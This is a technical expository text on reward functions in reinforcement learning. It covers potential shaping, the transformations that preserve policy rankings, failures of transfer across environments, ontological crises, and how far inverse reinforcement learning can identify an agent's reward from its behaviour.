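**Potential shaping** is less obvious. We choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In effect, the agent pays the potential of the state it leaves and collects the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over three steps, the additions to the return are

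[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a process that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, because γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does after the start. Since the agent does not choose its starting state, the expected return of every policy changes by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same.

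Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential shaping to gravity, where the energy needed to move an object between two points depends on their heights and not on the route. They build a version of vector calculus with discounting in which the shaping term is the gradient of the potential.

If episodes can end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) may not vanish. We can treat a terminal state as one in which the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 0 at each step. Shaping would add γΦ(s) − Φ(s) to each of those steps, which is 0 only if Φ(s) is 0. Skalse and colleagues therefore require terminal states to have a potential of zero, which removes the leftover term.

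An agent that gets a reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to B. F. Skinner, who trained animals in complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions, and the mathematics to a 1975 result by Porteus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) established the result for reinforcement learning and showed that some well-known bugs came from extra rewards that did not derive from a potential.

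Suppose state B is closer to the goal than state A, and an engineer gives the agent a reward of 9 for every move from A to B but no penalty for moving back. The agent can then collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. With potentials of 0 for A and 10 for B and a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for moving from A to B is still 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, but the reward for moving back is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The discounted total for the round trip is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

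Shaping can make a reward function hard to recognise. At the fork, let the potential of each state be the best return the agent can still get from there. This is 5 at the fork itself, 5.4 after one step of the long path, 6 after two steps, and 0 at the end. The short path now pays 5 − 5 = 0. The long path pays:

- 0 + 0.9 × 5.4 − 5 = −0.14 on the first step
- 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 5.4 = 0 on the second step
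- 6 + 0 − 6 = 0 on the third step

Both returns have fallen by 5, so the short path is still better by 0.14. The original rewards look like rewards for reaching the end of each path, while the new ones look like a small penalty for taking the wrong turn. An agent with the new rewards doesn't need to plan, because the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms that solve problems by adjusting the rewards until acting greedily is optimal.

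### Why there are no others

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. "All policies" includes bad ones and ones that choose actions at random.

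The proof is worth following because it explains where the potentials come from. For a given policy, let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is then

J = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. Successor redistribution is the freedom to change R without changing r. From here on we need only consider r.

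Now suppose that two reward functions rank all policies alike, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns they give. J₁ must then be some increasing function f of J₂. To see that f is a straight line, take two policies with J₂ equal to x and y, and flip a coin at the start to decide which one to follow. This averages their visit counts, and some single policy produces the same averages. Because J is a weighted sum of visit counts, both expected returns are averaged too, so

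f(½x + ½y) = ½f(x) + ½f(y)

The same holds for a coin with any bias. An increasing function with this property has the form f(x) = ax + b, with a greater than zero. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the same argument for the simpler case of a language model that chooses one response to each prompt. Random mixtures of policies serve the same purpose as lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work. Because the ranking of policies includes these mixtures, it is enough to determine an interval scale.

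The factor a is positive scaling. What remains is to find every change to r that adds the same constant to the expected return of every policy. Visit counts cannot take just any values, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. For each state s,

(discounted departures from s) = (probability of starting in s) + γ × (discounted arrivals in s)

There is one such constraint per state, and for each we can freely choose a number Φ(s), called the potential of that state. If we multiply each constraint by its potential and add them up, we find that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, the negative of the average potential of the starting state.

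Skalse and Abate show by counting dimensions that only changes made with potentials shift all policies equally. With two states and two actions, for example, r consists of four numbers. A policy has two free numbers, the probability of the first action in each state, and the visit counts also vary in two dimensions. That leaves 4 − 2 = 2 independent ways to change r while shifting all policies equally, and the two potentials account for both.

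Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which may seem to conflict with this theorem. They showed that apart from positive linear transformations of the reward, shaping is the only change sure to preserve the optimal policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Successor redistribution is also possible here because we assume that we know the transition probabilities.

The class of transformations that preserve the ranking also depends on which variables the reward takes as inputs. Many researchers let the reward depend only on the state and action, not on the next state. Redistribution alone then can't change the reward. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping is still possible for every choice of Φ if we replace Φ(s′) in the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with its expected value, which depends only on the state and action. This is equivalent to shaping the reward and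 then redistributing it, although neither step alone generally stays within the restricted format.

### The return is what lies on an interval scale

A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function leaves us two numbers to choose, the unit and the zero point. In an environment with 100 states, a reward function leaves us 101, a scale factor and a potential for each state, even before we consider redistribution. We have more numbers to choose because rewards describe the agent's preferences in more detail than the preferences require, not because rewards carry less information about them than utilities do.

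Skalse and colleagues make the connection to utility theory exact. They treat each whole course of events as an outcome and its return as the utility of that outcome. A preference over lotteries between courses then determines the return up to a positive affine transformation, as the last section explained for utilities in general. They prove that the positive affine transformations of the return correspond to two changes in the reward: positive scaling, and shaping with a potential that has the same value in every starting state. (The rewards for steps that can never occur are free, as before.)

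One direction follows from the telescoping sum. If every starting state has potential k, shaping subtracts k from every return. For the other direction, suppose that switching from one reward function to another lowers the return of every possible course by k. Any two continuations from a state s can follow the same opening to make two complete courses. Both returns fall by k, and the opening contributes the same change to each, so the returns of the two continuations must fall by the same amount. This amount depends only on s, so we can call it Φ(s). The reward for a step from s to s′ is the return from s minus the discounted return from s′, so it must change by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

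Fewer transformations preserve the ranking of lotteries over courses of events than preserve the ranking of policies, because the lotteries include comparisons that no agent in the environment ever faces. Suppose there are two starting states, each with probability 0.5, and we give the first a potential of 4 and the second a potential of 0. Every policy loses 2 on average, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But a course worth 5 from the first state now has a return of 1, while a course worth 3 from the second still has a return of 3, so the ranking of those two courses reverses.

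The same is true of redistribution. Changing the rewards for reaching A and B from 10 and 0 to 5 and 20 gave the agent no reason to act differently, since it could not influence which state came next. But a person asked which state they would rather see the agent reach would choose A under the first reward function and B under the second. A policy ordering therefore doesn't determine which outcome is better when chance decides between them.

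These results also determine which claims about rewards are meaningful in the sense of measurement theory. If rewards represent only an ordering of policies, "the agent gets a positive reward for opening the door" is not meaningful. We can give that step any reward we like by choosing the potential of the state before the door opens, then compensate in the rewards for other steps. The claim that one step earns more than another is not meaningful for the same reason.

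Every admissible change turns a policy's expected return J into aJ + b, so it is meaningful to say that switching from policy A to policy B is twice as large an improvement as switching from B to C. Some claims about single actions are also meaningful. An action's advantage is the expected return from taking it now and then following a given policy, minus the expected return from following that policy from the start. Shaping lowers both expected returns by Φ(s) and redistribution changes neither, so only scaling affects the advantage. The advantage therefore behaves like a ratio scale, and we can say that one mistake loses three times as much expected return as another. We can't meaningfully say that one step has three times the reward of another.

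### Two changes that look harmless but are not

Adding a constant to every reward, a change that an interval scale allows, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when the process never ends. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to every reward raises every return by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 in every state, because 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1.

At the fork, where the paths end after different numbers of steps, the same change reverses the agent's choice:

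| Path | Rewards | Return | After adding 1 to each step of the path | If the agent also gets 1 per step forever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Long | 0, 0, 6 | 4.86 | 7.57 | 14.86 |

The long path now gives rewards of 1, 1 and 7, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 7 = 7.57. Its return has risen by 2.71, while the short path's has risen by only 1, because the long path has more steps. The constant potential −10 breaks the rule that a terminal state must have potential zero. As the last column shows, the original ranking returns if we also add 1 to every idle step after the end, which makes the process endless again. "Add 1 to every reward" is therefore ambiguous unless we say whether it includes the steps after the episode ends.

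*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a more drastic case. If an agent receives a negative reward on every step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. If a constant large enough to make each step's reward positive is added, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant is harmless only if, from each state, every possible course has the same length.

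Training procedures can cause this problem even when the task stays the same. Developers often cut a long process into short episodes to give the agent more varied experience. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that an episode may then end in a state with nonzero potential, so shaping can change the optimal policy. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee. The paper's method nevertheless gives up the guarantee during exploration, because a potential that persists at the end of an episode encourages the agent more strongly, and recovers the optimal policy by other means.

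Squaring the rewards can also change the ranking, because it multiplies larger rewards by larger factors. Suppose that one path gives rewards of 3 and then 3, and another gives 5 and then 0. With γ = 0.9, the first path has a return of 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and ranks above the second, which has a return of 5. If we square every reward, the first path gives 9 and 9, for a return of 17.1, and the second gives 25 and 0, for a return of 25. The second path now ranks higher.

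Squaring preserves the order of non-negative rewards and keeps 0 at 0, and both paths have the same length. Cubing utilities changed only choices that involved gambles, but squaring rewards can change the ranking of policies even without uncertainty, because the return adds rewards together. An agent choosing between two moderate rewards and one large one needs to know more than their order.

Squaring the returns themselves would have kept the two paths in order, since 5.7² is greater than 5². But it would not have preserved the ranking of policies that choose between paths at random, and there may be no reward function that produces the squared returns.

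### Preserving only the best policies

Often all we want from a reward function is an optimal policy. In that case the rest of the ranking doesn't matter, and many more changes are admissible. Skalse and colleagues call them optimality-preserving transformations. A reward function R₂ results from such a transformation of R₁ if there is some function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

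E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. Here S′ is the next state, which may be uncertain, and E is the expected value.

Under this definition, a transformation can assign each state any number Ψ(s) (zero for terminal states) to serve as the best return obtainable from there. It then sets the rewards of the originally optimal actions so that each achieves exactly Ψ(s), and gives every other action any reward that leaves it short of Ψ(s). Under the new rewards, Ψ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the value of its best action. Since that equation has only one solution, Ψ is the best obtainable return, and the same actions are optimal as before. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other transformations preserve the set of optimal policies.

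Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and then the episode ends. Changing the rewards to 10, 0 and 9, or to 10, −1,000 and 9.99, preserves the optimal policy but reverses the order of the second and third actions. The optimal actions can be any one, any two or all three of them, which gives only seven cases. There are infinitely many possible policy orderings, because the ordering also depends on where the middle reward falls between the lowest and the highest, which here is nine tenths of the way up.

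Whether it matters that a change reorders the policies below the best one depends on how the rewards will be used. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. For example, if the rewards for three actions change from 10, 9 and 0 to 10, 0 and 9, the first action is still the best. But if training stops too early, with an agent that always takes the third action, that agent is nearly perfect by the new rewards and has the worst possible policy by the original ones. The same problem can arise if the best action later becomes impossible, or if somebody has to choose between two trained agents, neither of them optimal.

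The three transformations that preserve the ordering do not carry this risk. *Reward Shaping* points out that shaping doesn't change the gap between any policy and the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Redistribution doesn't change the gap either, and scaling multiplies every gap by the same factor.

However, a change that preserves the ranking of policies can still affect how well training goes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. It proves that an error in the rewards can slow training even if it preserves the ranking, and that an error that changes the ranking can be harmless or even helpful. Dividing every reward by 1,000, for example, preserves the ranking but makes the gradient 1,000 times smaller, so a basic method with a fixed step size will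 start out learning 1,000 times more slowly.

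## Do equivalent reward functions stay equivalent in a new environment?

Reward functions that rank all policies alike in one environment often stop being equivalent in another, and can even rank policies in opposite orders. This happens because two of the three changes that preserve this ranking depend on the environment. Successor redistribution preserves the expected reward of each action, which depends on the transition probabilities, and potential shaping depends on the discount rate. Only positive scaling depends on neither. This matters whenever someone learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another, for example when engineers train a robot in a simulator and then run it in a warehouse.

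### When the transition probabilities change

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the true reward is 10 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B. A learned reward function that assigns −10 to A and 20 to B gives the action the same expected reward, 5, so the two functions are equivalent here. In a new environment, the same action leads to A 90 per cent of the time and to B 10 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 9 under the true function and −7 under the learned one.

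| Reward function | Reward for A | Reward for B | Expected reward at 50/50 | Expected reward at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Learned | −10 | 20 | 5 | −7 |
| Another equivalent | 1,250 | −1,240 | 5 | 1,001 |

If the agent can instead take a safe action worth 4, it should gamble in both environments. With the learned rewards, it gambles in the first but takes the safe action in the second.

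We can get any expected reward we like in the new environment. To make it equal to some number L, we need rewards x and y for A and B such that

0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L

The solution is x = (L − 1)/0.8 and y = 10 − x. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for any two environments with the same states and actions. Whatever expected reward we choose for each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the environments, some reward function has exactly those expected rewards in the second environment and is equivalent to the true one in the first. The proof uses the same pair of equations, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

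Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second function, the same as under the first. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it intends, the second function rewards going left, so an agent following it would go the wrong way.

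The theorem holds however similar the two environments are, but when they are very similar, a large change in expected reward requires extreme rewards. If the probabilities in the first example change only from 50/50 to 51/49, an expected reward of −7 requires rewards of −595 and 605. If we know that all rewards lie between −10 and 20, the expected reward must stay between 4.7 and 5.3. This bound still doesn't help when the choice between two actions depends on a smaller difference. Skalse and Abate also discuss learners that look for simple reward functions. Such learners may do better than the worst case if the true reward function is simple.

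### When the discount rate changes

Changing the discount rate causes a similar problem with potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 5, or stop at a halfway state first and receive 0, then 5. With γ = 0.9, stopping first has a return of 4.5, so going straight is better.

If we give the halfway state a potential of 100, the rewards along the detour become 90 and −95. With γ = 0.9, the return is still 90 − 0.9 × 95 = 4.5. But with γ = 0.8, it is 90 − 0.8 × 95 = 14 instead of the 4 that the original rewards would give, so the agent now takes the detour.

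The added rewards cancel only at the discount rate we used to calculate them. If the halfway state has potential X, changing the discount rate from γ₁ to γ₂ leaves an error of (γ₁ − γ₂)X, so a large enough potential can outweigh all the other rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping can change the optimal policy in this way for any two different discount rates, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

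### Which changes are safe everywhere

If the discount rate stays fixed, positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the policy ordering under all transition probabilities. The potentials cancel along each sequence of states, so the probability of each sequence doesn't matter. Terminal states must still have a potential of zero, and a new environment may end episodes in different states. If the discount rate can also change, shaping preserves the ordering in every environment only if it uses the same potential in every state. In a process that never ends, this adds the same constant to every reward.

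Ng and colleagues proved that no other extra reward is safe to add if we know nothing about the transition probabilities. For example, when the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the extra reward, F, must leave all policies equally good. If two courses of events from the same state had different totals of F, some environment would let the agent choose between them, and one choice would be better. The total of F from each state onwards must therefore depend only on that state, and the last section showed that any such F is potential shaping.

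The original proof assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other. We usually know more than that. A robot might meet unexpected walls or slippery floors, but it will not jump between distant rooms. Ruling out some environments could in principle make other extra rewards safe.

Jenner and colleagues show that equivalent reward functions often do not stay equivalent in a new environment. They start from a graph of the transitions that might be possible and consider every environment that uses only those transitions. Suppose that whenever a state can lead to either of two next states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. Then potential shaping is still the only extra reward that is safe to add in all of these environments.

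Their vector calculus, in which shaping is a gradient, also gives a local test for whether an extra reward F is shaping. In ordinary vector calculus, the curl tests whether a field's total around a small loop is zero. The version for rewards compares F's discounted totals along two routes of two steps each, with the same start and end. If F is potential shaping, the two totals are equal.

For example, suppose an agent on a grid gets a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. With γ = 0.9, going right and then up earns a bonus of 1, but going up and then right earns only 0.9. The bonus is therefore not potential shaping, and it can make the agent go right too early. If the totals match for every such pair of routes, F is potential shaping, provided that any two steps from the same state can continue to a common state.

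These results concern extra rewards that are safe to add to any reward function. Two particular reward functions can rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities even if scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. In an example from Skalse and Abate, one action in state s₁ earns 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂. The second reward function swaps these two numbers. Everything else earns 0 under both. Because only one action earns anything, both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, with later uses discounted.

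Adding an action to this example can give the two reward functions different optimal actions. Suppose the agent also has an action in s₁ that earns 0.75, and both actions always keep it in s₁. The original action is then better under the first reward function, where it earns 1, but worse under the second, where it earns only 0.5.

Skalse and Abate show that if two reward functions must agree about all lotteries over courses of events from the same state, including lotteries that no policy could produce, they can differ only by scaling and shaping. This requirement is stricter than ranking policies alike under all transition probabilities, and they leave open the exact condition for the latter.

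### Would it help if rewards ignored the next state?

If rewards depend only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, and Skalse and colleagues note that the transfer theorem no longer applies. In the first example, the action would have a single reward of 5, which would stay at 5 in the new environment instead of turning into −7. But the true expected reward there is 9, so the learned reward would still be wrong. Restricting the inputs assumes that the true reward does not depend on the outcome, which may be false.

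If the agent instead collects its reward when it leaves A or B, each reward depends only on the current state and action. But subtracting 20 from the reward in A and adding 20 to the reward in B still makes no difference to any policy at 50/50, and a large difference at 90/10.

This change is potential shaping, with potentials of 20 for A and −20 for B. Shaping is normally safe under all transition probabilities. But when rewards ignore the next state, shaping uses that state's expected potential, so the formula in *Reward Shaping* contains those probabilities. Excluding the next state from the reward's inputs therefore removes redistribution but makes most shaping depend on the environment.

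Some changes of environment leave the optimal actions unchanged for every reward that depends only on the state and action. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that when two sets of transition probabilities are related in this way, a single matrix converts the values of states in one environment into their values in the other, whichever policy the agent follows.

A small example has two states and a discount rate of 0.5. In the first environment, the first action always switches the agent to the other state, and the second action does so half the time. In the new environment, the first action switches a quarter of the time and the second never does. The choice between the actions now has half as much effect on where the agent goes. But the agent also stays in each state longer, which makes the difference in value between the states exactly twice as large. These two effects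 cancel, so the best actions are the same in both environments.

### When the description of the world changes

So far the states themselves have stayed the same. Sometimes a new environment, or a better model of the old one, divides the world into different states. Scaling, shaping and redistribution change the numbers that a reward function assigns, but here we have to change the things it assigns them to. For this we need an additional map m from the new states to the old ones. The translated reward is then

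R′(s, a, s′) = R(m(s), a, m(s′))

The simplest case is relabelling, where m matches new states to old states one to one. If we relabel the transition probabilities and policies to match, every return stays the same. But if we use the wrong map and confuse A with B, the rewards of 10 and 0 go to the wrong states, and we can't detect the mistake using rules about scales.

If the new model divides an old state into several, each new state can keep the old state's reward. Merging states is harder. If reaching A gives a reward of 10 and reaching B gives 0, and we combine them into one state C, the reward for reaching C has to be an average of the two, weighted by how often the agent would have reached each. The average is 5 if the agent would have reached them equally often, and 9 if it would have reached A 90% of the time. If the agent can influence these proportions, the average also depends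 on its policy, so no single reward for C is right for every policy.

Giving all states equal weight does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how finely we divide them. If we split A into two states, equal weights give an average of 6.67 instead of 5. Jenner and colleagues point out that this problem is worse for continuous states, where a uniform weighting depends on how we parameterise them. For example, spreading weight evenly over a cube's possible side lengths does not spread it evenly over its possible volumes.

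An agent's concepts can also change as it learns. People thought jade was a single kind of stone until nineteenth-century chemists found that the name covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an agent assigned a utility of 10 to finding jade and 0 to finding any other stone. We could map both minerals to "jade", or we could map only jadeite to "jade" and treat nephrite as an imitation.

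In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the old utility of finding jade fixes only the probability-weighted average of the utilities of finding jadeite and finding nephrite. If the two are equally likely, an old utility of 10 is consistent with new utilities of 10 and 10, but also with 20 and 0. The rewards for A and B were undetermined for the same reason.

People disagree about whether values can survive such changes. Peter de Blanc, who named them "ontological crises" in 2011, proposed a map between the old and new models that matches the effects of actions as closely as possible. Each new state then gets the expected utility of the old states that correspond to it. This is promising when the models have similar structures, but structure alone may not determine the map. In the 50/50 example, if A and B have the same effects on what happens later, a map that swaps them matches the effects of every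 action exactly but gives each state the other's reward.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that, by default, learning what things are made of should not change what we value. Somebody who likes warmth has no reason to stop liking it after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. Wei Dai is less sure that human minds have a method for resolving ontological crises. Somebody who has lived to please a god and then stops believing in that god may find nothing in their new picture of the world that corresponds to the old goal.

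Warmth is an easy case because the new theory still contains something that plays the same role. For jade, the new theory contains two candidates, and either one fits all of the agent's earlier preferences. We would need further evidence to choose between them, such as the agent having always paid more for stones that turned out to be jadeite.

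## How much of an objective can be read off behaviour?

If we know how an agent turns rewards into actions, its behaviour can determine its reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. If we know nothing about how rational the agent is, every reward function fits its behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward function behind a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy given a reward function. Biologists use it to study animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks, such as driving, that people find easier to demonstrate than to define. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice.

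We can treat inferring an objective from behaviour as a measurement problem. The behaviour is the data, the reward function is the scale, and a behavioural model, such as "the agent always takes the best action", connects the two. To find the limits of this method, we assume the observer knows the environment and has watched long enough to know the agent's whole policy.

### When are the data good enough?

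We write f(R) for the data that an agent with reward function R would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), we cannot tell R₁ from R₂ however much of this data we have. Skalse and colleagues sort all reward functions into groups whose members produce the same data, and call the result the invariance partition of f. Each group is a uniqueness class, where the data are the relations that the reward values have to represent.

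A learned reward function doesn't have to be the true one, as long as it gives the right result when we use it. Write g(R) for whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, data that show only which of three actions is best suffice for choosing that action, but not for ranking the other two.

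The same rule orders data sources by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of reward functions that the other separates. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source. Some sources are incomparable, such as one that reveals only the best of three actions and one that reveals only the worst. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. Most of the sources they examined leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest observing the agent in several. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a proof that observations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee a reward function that works in a new one, even if they don't determine the reward completely.

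*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also aims for less than the exact reward, namely a reward function that leads a player to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Even finding such a function can be impossible if the observer sees the players follow only one fixed pair of policies.

### What three kinds of demonstrator reveal

An optimal agent's behaviour reveals the least about its objective. Its policy determines the reward function only up to the optimality-preserving transformations, which can reorder all the suboptimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this is too little to recover the ranking of all policies unless the environment has one state and two actions. An observer can recover even the set of optimal policies only if the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. If the agent always breaks ties the same way, the observer can't tell a tie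 from a strict preference.

A **Boltzmann-rational** agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. In each state it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage of a), where the advantage is measured against the best policy and β sets how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. The table compares the two agents in a single choice between three actions, with β = 1.

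| Rewards | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% |
| 2, 0, 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 66.5%, 9.0%, 24.5% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |

The optimal agent behaves the same way in all four cases, but the noisy agent behaves differently in each. We can recover the difference between two rewards by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the noisy agent's probabilities of choosing them and dividing by β. In the first row, ln(66.5/24.5) is 1, which is the difference between 2 and 1. We can detect any change to the rewards except adding the same constant to all three, so they lie on a difference scale.

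When there are many states, each has its own undetectable constant, called its potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. The policy therefore also determines the reward's scale, which we don't need to know to rank every policy in that environment.

Noise helps because a noisy agent makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of a mistake measures how bad it is. An optimal agent never makes the mistake, so its behaviour doesn't show how bad the mistake would have been. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed lotteries to measure differences in utility, and here the agent's own randomness serves the same purpose. A noisy agent also visits every state it can reach, whereas an optimal agent may never enter some states, and recordings of the optimal agent's behaviour then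 don't show what it would do there.

However, this extra information depends on the exponential formula and on knowing β. If we double all the rewards and halve β, the agent behaves the same way, so without β we can't determine the unit, and the advantages form only a ratio scale. If we know only that the agent takes its best actions most often, we can infer from the frequencies which actions are optimal, but not the size of the gaps in value between actions.

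Recovering the exact reward also takes a lot of data, because the agent rarely takes actions that are much worse than the best one. With β = 1, it takes an action that is worse by 10 only once for every 22,000 times it takes the best one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* gives a bound on the error in recovering the exact reward, and this bound grows as the rarest action becomes rarer.

An **entropy-maximising** agent chooses its policy to maximise expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) of the agent's choice in each state. Skalse and Abate suggest that this may describe people who avoid plans that a single slip would ruin, such as a train journey with tight connections. The policy leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the objective as a Boltzmann-rational one, but the two agents can behave very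 differently.

Suppose an agent with discount rate 0.9 chooses between two rooms. The first has a single exit worth 1, and the second has ten exits worth 0.5 each. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 compares the discounted values of the best exits, 0.9 and 0.45, and chooses the first room 61 per cent of the time. For an entropy-maximising agent with α = 1, the ten equally good exits add ln 10, or about 2.3, to the second room's value. This agent compares 0.9 with 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 and chooses the second room 83 per cent of the time.

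### The logarithm of the policy is already a reward function

For an entropy-maximising agent, we can write down a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly without any search. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of the observed policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. When α = 1, the reward is log π(a | s). The value of a state to this agent, including the bonus, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions, where Q is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows. If all later states have value 0, then Q = log π and exp(Q) = π. These probabilities sum to 1, and log 1 = 0, so the current state also has value 0, consistent with the assumption. The agent takes each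 action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which is π. For other values of α, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) multiplies log π by α.

In the first row of the table, the logarithms of the probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the true rewards minus 2.41. When the agent acts over several steps, log π is the true reward after potential shaping and averaging over next states, with the agent's own value for each state as the potential. This is the noisy version of the fork example, where shaping with the best obtainable returns left only a small penalty for a wrong turn.

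*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards consistent with such a policy. They are

log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

for any function ν of states, which may also vary with time in that paper's setting. This is potential shaping with the sign reversed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work in econometrics from 2002 and in machine learning from 2021.

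A reward function that fits somebody's behaviour perfectly is poor evidence of what they want, because the logarithm of their choice probabilities, log π, always fits perfectly. But log π can still be used to compare policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, when rewards are scaled so that α equals 1. An analyst could use this to estimate how much a user loses when a platform changes how it chooses for them, without knowing the user's true rewards. This works only if the transition probabilities and discount rate are the ones under which the user was originally choosing.

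To get a single reward function, we have to add an assumption. Economists often assume that one action, such as doing nothing, has a reward of 0 in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes choosing rewards with a simple structure, such as ones that are mostly zero. If we give "stay at home" a reward of 0 in all weather, but the person enjoys staying at home more when it rains, our rewards for other actions will be wrong too. They will still fit the observed behaviour just as well, so we can't detect the mistake from that behaviour.

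### What if we don't know how rational the agent is?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and must infer both R and p from it.

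Somebody who takes an umbrella whenever it rains may want to stay dry and be good at it. But they may also want to get wet and be consistently bad at it. In general, for any planner p we can define an anti-rational planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the descriptions agree in all of them.

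A person might also have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. Or they might be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, since a planner can ignore the reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy an assistant follows, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

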